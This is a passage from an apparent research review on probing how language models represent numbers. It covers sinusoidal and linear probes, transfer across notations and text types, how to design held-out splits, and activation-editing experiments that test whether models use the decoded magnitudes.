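| 590 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 680 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| 575 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With these periods, a little noise could change the probe's output from 580 to 680, but is unlikely to change it to 575, even though 575 is much closer. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how often it finds the exact number, but is a poor guide to how large its errors are.

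The waves also let the probe recognise numbers missing from its training data. All numbers share the same waves, so examples of 579 and 581 help to set the score for 580. A classifier with separate weights for each number would learn nothing useful about 580 without an example of it. Kadlčík and colleagues' probe mixed a fixed set of waves, and Štefánik and colleagues thought this might generalise poorly. Their own probe learns one wave per feature. They found that penalising the amplitudes, which encourages the probe to rely on few waves, made it more accurate on new numbers.

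### What counts as natural text

Štefánik and colleagues took their natural text from eight public datasets in four domains.

| Domain | Kind of text | Combined size of the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Word problems and reasoning questions | about 570,000 |
| Medical | Diagnostic codes and classifications | about 100,000 |
| Culinary | Recipes | about 6,800 |
| Temporal | Dates in legal documents | 50 |

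The numbers that the probes had to read in the test set never appeared as targets in training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising which token goes with which value. Across six models, sinusoidal probes trained and tested on natural text were over 90 percent accurate in most cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers.

Arithmetic datasets make up 84 percent of the mixture by size, so they would dominate the training data unless the researchers sampled the four domains more evenly. The medical text includes diagnostic codes such as E11, where the 11 is part of a label and doesn't stand for a quantity. Reading the 11 correctly shows that a probe can identify the numeral, but it isn't evidence that the model represents it as a quantity.

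### Transfer in one direction

Štefánik and colleagues compared natural text with templates in one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They trained one set of probes on natural text and another on synthetic arithmetic, then tested both sets on both kinds of text at every layer. Each set did well on new numbers in the kind of text it was trained on, but only the natural-text probes also did well on the other kind. The researchers plot these accuracies as curves without stating the values, and describe the natural-text probes as much more robust.

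Changing the layer reduced the probes' accuracy less than changing the text did. Probes trained at one layer generally worked at the same model's other layers, except the first and last. When the researchers trained probes on every layer but one, accuracy on the omitted layer was close to 100 percent throughout the middle layers of all six models. They attribute this mainly to each layer adding its output to the existing vector, so that much of the vector carries over.

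Štefánik and colleagues recommend training probes on natural text and warn against drawing general conclusions about a model from synthetic prompts alone. They also argue that the model represents numbers consistently in every context. The natural-text probes could decode numbers in both settings, so the failure of the template probes doesn't contradict this claim.

### Why templates may produce worse probes

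A hypothetical hidden state with only two entries can produce one-sided transfer. In this example, a linear probe predicts log-magnitude, m, rescaled to have a variance of 1. The first entry is m + c, where c depends on the surrounding text, and the second entry is c.

In a template the surrounding text never changes, so c is constant, say zero. A probe trained there uses only the first entry, and its R² is 1. In ordinary text c varies. If c also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to m, the template probe's errors have the same variance as m, and its R² falls to 0. A probe trained on ordinary text learns to subtract the second entry from the first, which gives m. This also works in the template, so its R² is 1 in both settings.

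The template probe fails here because its training data lacked the variation it had to cancel. It may also rely on cues that exist only in the template. In prompts like 320 + 580 =, the second number always follows a plus sign, and the model may already be computing features for the addition. Those features would track the number's value in every training example but be absent when the number appears in a recipe. In varied training text, such cues don't reliably track the value.

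Both explanations are conjecture. The probes' weights provide slight evidence of interference from context. In the first and last layers, information about a number is spread over many features. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that these features also carry information about language, which makes the number harder to recover from natural text. But they didn't test why the template probes failed.

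The asymmetry may also arise because the natural text includes many maths problems, whose worked solutions often contain equations much like the templates. The templates contain nothing like a recipe, so the change in format may have been much smaller for the natural-text probes than for the template probes. Training a probe only on the recipes, dates and medical codes would better test whether variety itself helps.

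The probes may also have differed in size. In the study, the probes trained and tested on natural text used 500 waves instead of the default 100. If the template probes used the default, part of the gap could come from the probes' design.

### Numbers in scientific papers

Yuchi and colleagues also moved from a fixed question to real documents, and their results were much worse. They shuffled a large collection of open-access papers, took the first 100,000 full texts and dropped any longer than 30,000 tokens. They ran whole papers through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each numeral that matched one of two search patterns. The final dataset has 5,000 samples, apparently one numeral each, split into 4,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

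For Mistral-7B, the best probe on papers had an R² of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19.06 percent, compared with more than 0.998 and about 2.3 percent on the fixed question. Yuchi and colleagues trained this probe on papers, so the result shows that numbers there are harder to decode, not that a probe failed to transfer. They don't report how a probe trained on the fixed question would do on papers.

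A few very large errors would explain why the median error on scientific papers is only 19 percent while R² is only 0.51. If the errors were normally distributed instead, that median would imply a standard deviation of 0.37 in log₂ units. An R² of 0.51 would then require the numbers themselves to have a standard deviation of only 0.53, which would put about two thirds of them within a factor of 1.45 of the average. Numbers in scientific papers surely vary far more than that.

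A few large errors can sharply lower R² while barely changing the median relative error. Suppose that the log₂ values have a standard deviation of 4, which is a factor of 16, and that the probe is as accurate as above on 98 percent of numerals. On the other 2 percent, it decodes 10^−3 as 10^3, an error of about 20 log₂ units. These errors add 7.9 to the mean squared error and lower R² to about 0.50, but the median relative error stays near 19 percent. Plotting the errors by notation and by exponent would show whether something like this happened.

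A low median error isn't conclusive either, because if many of the numerals were close in size, a probe could get one by always guessing a typical value. Yuchi and colleagues don't report the error for such a guess.

### Why the paper scores and the synthetic scores don't compare

The numerals in the papers differ in kind from those in the synthetic questions. The search pattern for ordinary notation requires a decimal point with digits on both sides, so it finds 0.05 and 3.14 but skips 580. The main synthetic experiments used only whole numbers, whose digit count indicates their size much better than a decimal's does.

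Scientific notation also differs from that in the synthetic data. The second pattern matches forms such as 5.8 x 10 -3, with a letter x instead of a multiplication sign and a space instead of a caret. It also accepts negative exponents, which the synthetic data lacked.

Some of the target values may be wrong. Applied literally, the pattern for ordinary numerals would extract 234.5 from 1,234.5, because it doesn't allow for commas. It would also extract 3.2 from "Section 3.2", which is the correct number but not a quantity.

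The probe for papers also had less training data. It was trained on 4,000 numerals, slightly fewer than its 4,097 parameters, while the mixed-notation probe was trained on 16,000. This shortage may explain part of the low score. Scoring the probe after training on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 numerals would show whether it was still improving with more data.

Yuchi and colleagues don't give the variance of the numbers in the papers, so an R² of 0.51 could mean that predictions are typically off by a factor of 3 or by a factor of 30. The median relative error is easier to interpret across datasets, but the change in numerals and the smaller training set still affect it.

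### Whether the test papers were new

Yuchi and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the numerals from one paper on the same side of the split. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, doesn't mention a split by paper either. This matters because the same number, such as a dose of 0.25, may appear in a paper's abstract, methods and a table. If one mention is in the training set, the others are easier for the probe to predict.

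How much this could inflate the scores depends on how the researchers chose the 5,000 samples. If they drew them at random from 100,000 papers with similar numbers of numerals, only about 4 percent of the test numerals would share a paper with a training numeral. If they took every numeral from each paper until they had enough, most test numerals would probably share a paper with a training numeral, and an R² of 0.51 would overstate how well the probe works on a new paper.

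### The different roles of numbers

Yuchi and colleagues attribute the low R² to a single linear probe being unable to handle all the roles that numbers have in papers, where a measured length, a p-value and a section number can all look like decimals. They suggest using a small neural network as the probe, or several linear probes that each look at a different subspace. Using several probes would require a way to choose among them without knowing the true value. Otherwise, adding probes would improve the score just by giving more chances to be right.

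The results from Štefánik and colleagues count somewhat against this explanation. Their natural text also mixes quantities, dates and labels, yet a single probe at each layer usually read the numbers correctly. Their sinusoidal probe is still partly limited by linearity, since each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state. But it can combine many features, and it only had to read whole numbers that each fit in one token. Mistral-7B splits 0.0512 into six tokens and has to assemble the value from them. The lower score on papers may be due more to this than to the different roles numbers play.

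Training both kinds of probe on the same papers, with the same numerals, would help separate these causes. So far, the evidence supports only half of Yuchi and colleagues' description of the representation in papers as "noisy" but "invariant". The noise is evident, but showing invariance would require a probe that keeps working when the role or notation is unfamiliar.

### Error detectors that transfer

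Probes trained on simple prompts sometimes work on other kinds of text. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on bare sums and found that the probes still worked inside step-by-step solutions to word problems. These probes predict whether the answer the model is about to write will be wrong, rather than reading a number from the text.

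The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign. The model got only about 1 percent of the sums wrong, nearly always in the hundreds digit, so the researchers built a set of 800 sums with many more errors. One detector combined two probes, one for the hundreds digit the model would write and one for the correct digit, and reported an error when they disagreed. Another was a small neural network trained directly on right and wrong answers. Most detectors were more than 90 percent accurate in late layers, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

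For the harder setting, they used word problems that need only addition and told the model to write every step as an equation. The detectors trained on the bare sums reached about 85 percent accuracy on these steps without retraining. Detectors trained on the steps themselves reached 80 to 90 percent, so the change of setting had little effect on accuracy.

The bare sums and the word problem have a lot in common, however. In both, the probe reads the hidden state at an equals sign, just after two numbers and a plus sign. The prompts for the bare sums asked for the same equation format and included two worked examples in it. The word problem adds text earlier in the prompt, but the tokens nearest the probe hardly change.

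In both settings, the model also has to produce the first digit of a sum. The last layers must put the hidden state in a form that the model's final step can turn into the right token. That step is the same for every prompt, which favors a common code in those layers. After a numeral in the middle of a recipe, however, the next token may be "grams" or "minutes", so the hidden state doesn't have to represent the number in a standard way.

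Probes trained on bare sums with three- to five-digit numbers performed worse when Sun and colleagues let the model write its reasoning freely, as a numbered list that mixed words and calculations. The researchers read the hidden state just before the first digit of each result.

| Probe, trained on bare sums | Correct digit, free-form steps | Digit the model writes, free-form steps |
|---|---|---|
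| Small neural network | 69% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 87% |
| Circular | 49% | 66% |

The best error detector was 72 percent accurate. Each figure comes from the layer that did best on the test data, so all of them are probably a little high. Probes for the digit the model was about to write transferred much better than probes for the correct digit, as expected if the shared code mainly represents the output.

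The 85 percent on structured steps also has a weakness, because the wrong steps tested tended to come later in their solutions than the right ones. The researchers tested the first equation in solutions without mistakes and the first wrong equation in solutions with one. Later equations often include a running total with four digits, so a detector trained on three-digit sums might flag some of them because they look unfamiliar. Testing right and wrong steps from the same position, with numbers of the same length, would rule this out.

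## Choosing what to hold out

A test can detect only the failures that its data make possible. If the same values appear in training and testing, for example, the test can't show whether the probe has memorised them. The table lists six ways of splitting the data, from the weakest test to the strictest.

| What the probe has not seen | False explanation ruled out | Explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|
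| Random examples | The probe memorised individual texts | It stores an answer for each value, and values recur |
| Values | It stores an answer for each value | It reads the digit count, the exponent or the first digits |
| Digit lengths or ranges | It stores an answer for each length or exponent | It counts digits, or reads the exponent as a number |
| Templates | It relies on the wording around the numeral | It relies on the notation |
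| A notation | It relies on one notation's spelling | It relies on a surface feature that all the notations share |
| A dataset | It relies on how the researcher generated the examples | It relies on a surface feature that both datasets share |

A stricter split doesn't automatically include the weaker ones. If a researcher tests on a new notation but reuses the training values, memorisation could still explain the result, so a good test combines several rows.

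### Unseen values

In their 2019 study, Wallace and colleagues tested probes on numbers left out of training. They shuffled the integers in a range, trained the probes on 80 percent of them and tested on the rest. As a check, they also trained probes on random vectors, one for each number. On integers from 0 to 99, these probes had a root-mean-square error of 29.9, about the same as always guessing the mean. Random vectors have no pattern that a probe could use to predict the value of a number it hasn't seen.

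However, a probe can infer an unseen value's size from its spelling. On integers from 0 to 9,999, an untrained character-level network gave an error of 44, lower than any of the four pretrained embeddings in the study, which included ELMo, the best of them, at 62 and BERT at 432. A good score on unseen values therefore doesn't show that the model learned to encode size during training.

### Unseen lengths and ranges

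Suppose a hidden state has one entry for each digit length, equal to 1 for numbers of that length and 0 for all others. A probe trained on numbers of 2 to 9 digits can learn a weight for each entry and reach an R² of 0.988. If the training data contain no three-digit numbers, the ridge penalty keeps the weight for the three-digit entry at zero, and the probe decodes 580 as about 340,000. Holding out a length therefore exposes a probe that looks up a value for each digit length.

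Holding out three-digit numbers doesn't expose a probe that reads the digit count on a continuous scale, because the probe can interpolate between two and four digits. Scientific notation has a similar problem. The exponent is itself a number, and its token's vector probably reflects its size, so a probe might place an exponent correctly without having seen it in training.

Wallace and colleagues also trained probes on integers from −500 to 500 and tested them on integers from −2,000 to 2,000. The probes were accurate inside the training range but failed outside it. With BERT, predictions usually stayed near the largest training value, while with word2vec they fell as the numbers grew.

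In another task, the probe was trained on numbers from 0 to 150 and had to pick the largest of five numbers. With BERT, it was right 35 percent of the time for numbers from 151 to 160 and 11 percent of the time for numbers from 151 to 180. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time in both cases.

These failures may come from the probes rather than the embeddings. In one control, Wallace and colleagues replaced the embedding with the number's value on a logarithmic scale. Even within the training range, the probe's error on integers up to 9,999 was 275, much higher than with ELMo. Since the probe did poorly even when its input contained the answer, a failure to extrapolate is weak evidence that a representation doesn't encode magnitude.

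Success outside the training range is more informative. *H-Probes* (2026) trained probes to recover distances in trees of depths 1 and 2, and the probes transferred substantially to depths 3 and 4.

### Held-out places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, held out larger blocks of data. They trained ridge probes on Llama-2's hidden states to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and headlines. A latitude probe could succeed even if the model represented only a place's country, because the probe would learn each country's latitude from the training labels, just as a number probe can learn a typical size for each digit length.

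To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and scored the probe on it. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. An item's error is the share of all items whose predictions land closer to that item's true position than its own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for Llama-2-70B.

| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
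|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Accuracy on dates barely fell. For places, the probe tended to get the relative position of a country left out of its training data right but its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents location, while the probe memorises how to convert that representation into map coordinates. They add that the model might have features for groups that cross country borders, which this test would miss.

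Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with much larger blocks and got worse results. When the test held out a whole continent, probes on Llama-2-7B, Pythia-2.8B and simple word vectors did worse than predicting the continent's mean coordinates, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22. When it held out a fifth of the death years, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with 0.78 and 0.70 on the original random split.

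Barenholtz also found that a predictor given only a place's country would have an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions correlated only 0.35 with latitude and 0.23 with longitude. A number probe can likewise get a high R² from digit count alone.

Barenholtz's results don't necessarily contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's. If one country is held out, its neighbours are still in the training data, but holding out a whole continent requires much more extrapolation. Refitting the offset and slope would show how much of the failure is only poor calibration.

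Testing a number probe requires holding out both narrow and wide blocks of numbers. Leaving out only three-digit numbers keeps 99 and 1,000 in the training data, so the probe has examples on both sides of the gap. Leaving out every number above a million tests whether the probe can extrapolate to numbers larger than any it was trained on.

The spelling of a place name can also reveal where the place is. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's data from short strings of characters in the names. For New York City, this gave an R² of 0.33, while the published probes had 0.22 for Llama-2-7B and 0.36 for Llama-2-70B. Borough names and street numbers could therefore explain the New York scores. For world places, spelling gave 0.61 and the probes had 0.88 and 0.91, so spelling explains much but not all of the score.

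### Unseen notations and datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole types of item, which closely resembles holding out a notation. A latitude probe could combine one direction for cities with another for lakes, as a number probe can for two notations. When a type was held out, the Llama-2-70B probe's error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures.

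For artworks, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation remained high. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to a wrong offset, because types such as books and films have different typical dates. If they are right, refitting the offset could correct much of the error.

A full train-and-test grid can show differences that a single overall score would hide. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one kind of grammatical rule at a time and tested them on the others. The probes usually transferred, but when the training and test rules matched, accuracy was on average 14.0 percent higher at the critical region of the sentence and 6.6 percent higher at the final region.

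Success on a different dataset is impressive, but a failure is hard to explain because many things have changed at once. Garg examined published probes that detect whether a statement is true. Those trained on statements comparing two numbers were 97 percent accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations. A classifier trained on the same comparisons, but using only the wording, was 49 percent accurate, no better than guessing.

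A surface feature that predicts one label in one dataset can also predict the opposite label in another. When Garg trained the wording classifier on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" ones, it scored 0 percent. The published probes scored 7 percent with Llama-2-13B and 55 percent with Llama-2-70B. A probe that does much worse than guessing may have learned a cue that predicts the wrong label in the new dataset. Running a wording or spelling baseline through the same transfer test helps detect this.

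### Separate data for choosing and scoring

Any split loses its value if researchers use the test data to make choices. Wu, Zhao and Chen require that any neuron, direction or setting chosen on one part of the data be scored on another. When they looked for neurons selective for particular concepts, d′, a standard measure of how well a signal separates two groups, was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons. On new data it was about 2, and for several concepts the chosen neuron did worse than the baseline for made-up concepts.

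Choosing a layer on the test data carries the same risk, as with Levy and Geva's best layer for number words.

### A complete design

A fairly small experiment can combine these precautions. The researcher draws 250 whole numbers of each length from 3 to 10 digits, 2,000 in all, and writes each one in four notations.

| Notation | 580 | 5,830,000 | What gives the order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
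| Ordinary digits | 580 | 5830000 | Number of digits |
| Scientific notation | 5.8 × 10^2 | 5.83 × 10^6 | Exponent |
| Number words | five hundred and eighty | five million eight hundred and thirty thousand | Words such as "hundred" and "million" |
| Devanagari digits | ५८० | ५८३०००० | Number of digits |

Each value has at most three significant digits. This keeps the number words short and stops scientific numerals from getting longer as values increase, since 5.83 × 10^2 and 5.83 × 10^6 are equally long.

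The researcher puts each numeral into five templates, making 40,000 short texts. The templates must differ before the numeral, since later text can't affect its hidden state. Each text should contain only one number. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, storing the numeral's hidden state at every layer takes about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

#### Splitting the values

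Before writing any numerals, the researcher assigns 1,200 values to training, 400 to validation and 400 to testing. All the texts for a value stay in the same split, so 580 and 5.8 × 10^2 are always together. Three templates are for training, one for validation and one for testing.

Splitting the numerals instead would cause a leak. With the same proportions, the training data would contain the values of 94 percent (1 − 0.4³) of the test numerals in at least one other notation. The model might give 580 and 5.8 × 10^2 a common feature that identifies the number without placing it on a scale. A probe trained on several notations could store the answer for that feature and appear to transfer.

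Splitting by value still leaves a smaller leak. About 72 percent of the test values would share their leading digits with a training value of another length, as 583 does with 583,000. In scientific notation, a probe could then add a memorized answer for 5.83 to one for the exponent. Keeping all values with the same leading digits in the same split would prevent this.

#### Choosing the layer and the penalty

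The researcher chooses the layer and ridge penalty for a probe trained on one notation using validation values in that notation. Leaving out one text at a time would work poorly for choosing the penalty, because the training data would still include texts with the same value in other templates.

A better way to choose the layer for a probe trained on three notations is to train the probe on two of them, score it on the third, and repeat until each has been the test notation. The researcher picks the layer with the best average score, which is where probes transfer best, and retrains the probe there on all three notations. The fourth notation is not used to choose the layer.

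#### Filling the grid

Training a probe on each notation and testing it on all four gives a 4 × 4 grid. A separate row shows the leave-one-format-out results, where a probe trained on three notations is tested on the fourth. This row matters because a probe trained on all four can score well even if the notations share no direction.

Every cell should include R², the correlation, and the slope and offset of the line that recalibrates the predictions. A perfect probe has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. The researcher fits the line on the validation values in the test notation and applies it to the test values.

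The diagonal of the grid, where the training and test notations match, is the reference for the other cells. If a probe trained on Devanagari digits does badly on them, poor transfer from ordinary digits is weak evidence against a shared code. Garg gives an example of why a reference matters. After a change in the data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the model's hidden states captured about the same share of the available information as before.

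The leave-one-format-out probes have three times as much training data as the single-notation probes. The researcher should also train the leave-one-format-out probes on a third of their texts, to separate the effect of format variety from that of the amount of data.

#### Measuring uncertainty

Texts with the same value are not independent, so the researcher should resample values rather than individual texts. In each round, the researcher draws 400 test values with replacement and includes every text for each value drawn. Using the same draw for every cell also gives uncertainty ranges for the differences between cells. If a cell contains all five templates, treating its texts as independent could make the range too narrow by a factor of up to the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

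Probing studies in other fields already resample whole groups. Barenholtz resampled countries and centuries, and Garg resampled building complexes in New York. A number study that keeps values with the same leading digits together should resample those groups. However, resampling doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of notations, and four leave-one-format-out scores are a small sample for predicting the score on a fifth format.

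### Breaking the link between spelling and size

All four notations clearly mark the order of magnitude, so a probe may transfer by using those markers. Every notation must give some cue to a number's size, but unusual forms can remove one cue at a time.

Padding numerals with zeros after the decimal point weakens the link between a number's size and its total length. For example, 580.000 has six digits but the same value as 580. A predictor that counts all the digits has an R² of 0.988 without padding, 0.49 when each numeral gets a random number of zeros from 0 to 7, and 0 when every numeral is padded to 12 digits in total. However, a probe could still count the digits before the decimal point.

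The random decimals in Yuchi and colleagues' second dataset weaken the link between a number's total digit count and its magnitude. If each number of decimal places was equally common, the digit count would still predict log-magnitude with an R² of about 0.78.

Padding a number to three decimals can make it ambiguous. German and several other languages use a point to separate thousands, so 580.000 can mean 580,000. A model trained on many languages might interpret it that way, and the probe would then appear to be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Padding to two or four decimals avoids the problem.

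Scientific notation with a free leading factor is a stronger test. The number 580 can be 58 × 10^1, 5.8 × 10^2 or 0.058 × 10^4, so the exponent alone no longer gives the number's size. A probe that learned only the exponents in standard scientific notation would decode 0.058 × 10^4 as about 47,500. Randomly shifting the decimal point by up to three places in either direction lowers that probe's R² from 0.988 to about 0.24.

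Exponents and sizes are still correlated after these shifts. A new probe that used only the exponent could reach an R² of about 0.56. The researcher should therefore also compute R² separately for each exponent, where a probe that uses only the exponent scores at most 0.

Forms such as 0.058 × 10^4 are rare in ordinary text, so a probe may fail on them only because the model is unfamiliar with them. Training a second probe on these forms helps to check this. If the second probe does well on new values, the hidden states contain the size, and the first probe's failure to transfer is informative. If the second probe also does badly, the model may never have worked out the value. Phrases such as "580 thousand" and "0.58 million" offer a more natural test, since both mean 580,000 and such phrases appear in news and business reports.

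### What number studies have tested

Researchers appear to have run only parts of this design. Wallace and colleagues split by value and studied digits, number words, decimals and negative numbers, but they probed each form separately, so their results fill only the diagonal of the grid.

Yuchi and colleagues filled a 2 × 2 grid for ordinary and scientific notation. They chose layers on validation data, as the design requires, but they used one prompt and don't mention splitting by value. Štefánik and colleagues split by value and filled a 2 × 2 grid for natural text and arithmetic templates. They also tested on a layer left out of training, which applies the same method to layers instead of notations.

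Levy and Geva tested transfer between one pair of formats, from digits to number words. Gould and colleagues came closest to a leave-one-format-out test with their twelve Roman numerals. No published number study appears to have combined a grid of four notations with recalibrated scores, or to have tested probes on scientific notation with a leading factor that varies.

### Interpreting the results

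The scores in the grid are most useful in combination, because the same failed transfer can have different causes.

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe does badly on the notation it was trained on | The probe can't read the size in that notation, so transfer to it is not a fair test |
| Single-notation probes fail on other notations, but leave-one-format-out probes succeed | A shared direction exists, and training on one notation didn't lead the probe to it |
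| Transfer works from one notation to another but not back | One direction works in both notations, but only one of the two training sets led to it |
| Transfer fails, but a new slope and offset restore the score | The probe's direction works in both notations, and only its calibration fails |
| All transfer fails, even after recalibration | Separate codes are likely, but a shared direction that the probes hardly used is still possible |
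| Transfer succeeds overall, but R² within each digit length is near 0 | The notations share a code for order of magnitude at most |
| Transfer succeeds between the four notations but fails on unusual forms, although probes trained on those forms do well | The success was probably false and came from a surface feature common to the four notations |
| Transfer to unusual forms fails, and so do probes trained on them | The forms may be unfamiliar to the model, so the test doesn't settle the question |
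| Transfer succeeds everywhere, including within digit lengths and on unusual forms | There is strong evidence for a shared direction that tracks magnitude |

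## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that works in every notation shows that the hidden states contain a number's size in a common, readable form, but the model may not use that form when it answers. Cacioli found that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both arrange numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. When asked which of two ordinary numerals was larger, Llama was right 99.9 percent of the time, but Mistral was right only 50.0 percent because its choice depended on the position of the options. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and see whether its answers change.

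### Editing a hidden state

A linear probe predicts log-magnitude as w·h + b. Adding the vector δw/‖w‖² to the hidden state h raises this prediction by δ. With base-2 logarithms and δ = 1, a probe that decoded a numeral as 580 would decode it as 1,160 after the edit. Suppose a researcher makes this edit at the last token of 580 in the question "Which is larger, 580 or 900?" and lets the later layers run as usual. If those layers take the number's size from the probe's direction, the answer should change from 900 to 580.

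An edit can also change an answer just by damaging the hidden state. Wu, Zhao and Chen guard against this when they steer models towards concepts such as Paris. They require that pushing the hidden state along the target's direction makes the target more likely than a control concept, that pushing it along the control's direction does the reverse, and that random directions do neither. For numbers, raising the edited number's decoded size should make the model favour that number, and lowering it should make the model favour the other one.

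The layer and the strength of the edit also matter. At one hand-picked setting, between 25 and 88 percent of concepts passed these tests, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. When Wu, Zhao and Chen used a larger set of concepts, choosing the setting on some and scoring it on others, the range was 71 to 100 percent. Strengthening the edit improved results up to a point, then degraded the model's output. So a failed edit at one arbitrary setting is weak evidence that a model does not use a direction.

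A weak effect is also hard to interpret because the model may read size from a different direction than the probe does. In the small model of failed transfer, the probe trained on format A had a weight of 0.198 on the shared coordinate s and 0.794 on the format-specific coordinate f. An edit along the probe's direction that raises its prediction by 1 raises f by 1.19 but s by only 0.30. If the later layers use s alone, they receive less than a third of the intended change. The full effect would require an edit 3.4 times as large, which could push f far outside its normal range.

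### Flipping one digit

Levy and Geva edited single digits in Llama 3 8B. Their circular probes place each digit on a circle, so reversing a hidden state's component in the plane of that circle should add 5 to the digit and drop any carry. For example, flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" for every number from 0 to 999 and made the edit at layer 3, before attention had likely moved the number to the end of the prompt.

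The last column below is the share of randomly chosen numbers from 0 to 999 that would land within one step of the intended digit.

| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | about 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | about 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

An edit with no effect would leave the digit five steps away, so it would not count as close. The results for tens and units are good evidence that the model uses these directions. The result for hundreds is weaker evidence, since a random answer would often be close.

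However, the edits were far from natural. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may contain other copies of the number, or that some information had already moved elsewhere before layer 3. The task also requires only copying, so a model could do it without representing how large 375 is.

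For comparison, Levy and Geva tried a linear edit aimed at a specific number, based on the method of Zhu and colleagues. It produced that exact number less than 1 percent of the time. This is a harsh test of a magnitude code, because linear probes rarely decode numbers exactly. A fairer test would check whether the answer moved by roughly the intended factor, but they don't report how often the linear edit came close.

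### Early layers, late layers and later tokens

Cacioli edited hidden states along the direction of a log-magnitude probe and measured how much the probability of the model's choice changed. The planned experiment used comparisons of ordinary numerals, which the models already got right at least 97 percent of the time. Cacioli found no reliable effect there. An unplanned follow-up used harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". The table gives the effect of the probe's direction divided by the average effect of ten random directions.

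| Model | Early layer | Layer where distances best fit a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.1 (layer 5) | 1.2 (layer 23) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.9 (layer 13) | 2.3 (layer 22) |

Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest magnitude geometry aren't the ones the model uses for comparison. The evidence comes mostly from Llama, because the two Mistral layers barely differ. The effects are also small. At Llama's layer 5, the probability moved by 2.8 percentage points on average. For layer 23, Cacioli gives 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another, and only the second figure fits the ratio of 1.2.

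The probe's direction is also uncertain, because many other directions would fit the 26 training numbers equally well. And late layers might use magnitude nonlinearly, or magnitude might be spread over several directions. An edit along one direction would miss either case.

An edit can also seem to fail because the researcher checks the wrong part of the answer. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 dimensions that control Gemma4-12B's answers into nine that line up with the model's output digits and 13 that have no direct effect on the next digit. When they replaced only those 13 with values from another problem, the model gave that problem's answer in 3 to 6 percent of cases, which suggests that it hardly uses them.

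A second experiment showed, however, that the model uses the 13-dimensional part for the second digit, which it writes one step later. The researchers combined the nine-dimensional part from a problem whose answer was, say, 52 with the 13-dimensional part from one whose answer was 57. The model wrote 57 in 69 percent of such cases, compared with 9 percent when the 13-dimensional part came from an unrelated number.

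Models also differ in how much their answers depend on sine-wave patterns. Juan and colleagues picked out the 11 directions in the answer subspace that most resembled sine waves. These accounted for 84 percent of the subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23 percent in Gemma.

### Repairing wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues used their sinusoidal probes to correct arithmetic mistakes. They trained the probes on prompts such as "The result of 12 × 14 is" to predict the correct result. For every whole number from 0 to 999, they built a vector that the probes would read as that number. When a model was about to answer wrongly, they blended its hidden state with the vector for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and up to 42 percent of division errors, depending on the model and layer.

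The repairs show that later layers can turn what the probe reads into an output, but not that the model had worked out the right answer, because the researchers supplied it. Even this may be weak evidence about how the model represents numbers, because the researchers edited upper layers, where a vector could work simply by favouring the right output token. The percentages are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best blend for each layer and operation. A stricter test would steer correct answers towards a chosen wrong number and count how often the model wrote that number.

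Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, wrote the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems, and looked for neurons that affected the answer in all three. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem as code or a word problem but failed on the equation, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this fixed more than 97 percent of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85 percent of multiplication errors. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons fixed almost none.

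Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit. Their experiment shows that activations from one format work in another, which no probe can show. But the activations were copied from a run that had already solved the same problem, at the final token and in the second half of the network, just before the model wrote the answer. They may have carried little more than the finished answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model represents the two input numbers in the same way in each format.

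### The gap between probe and answer

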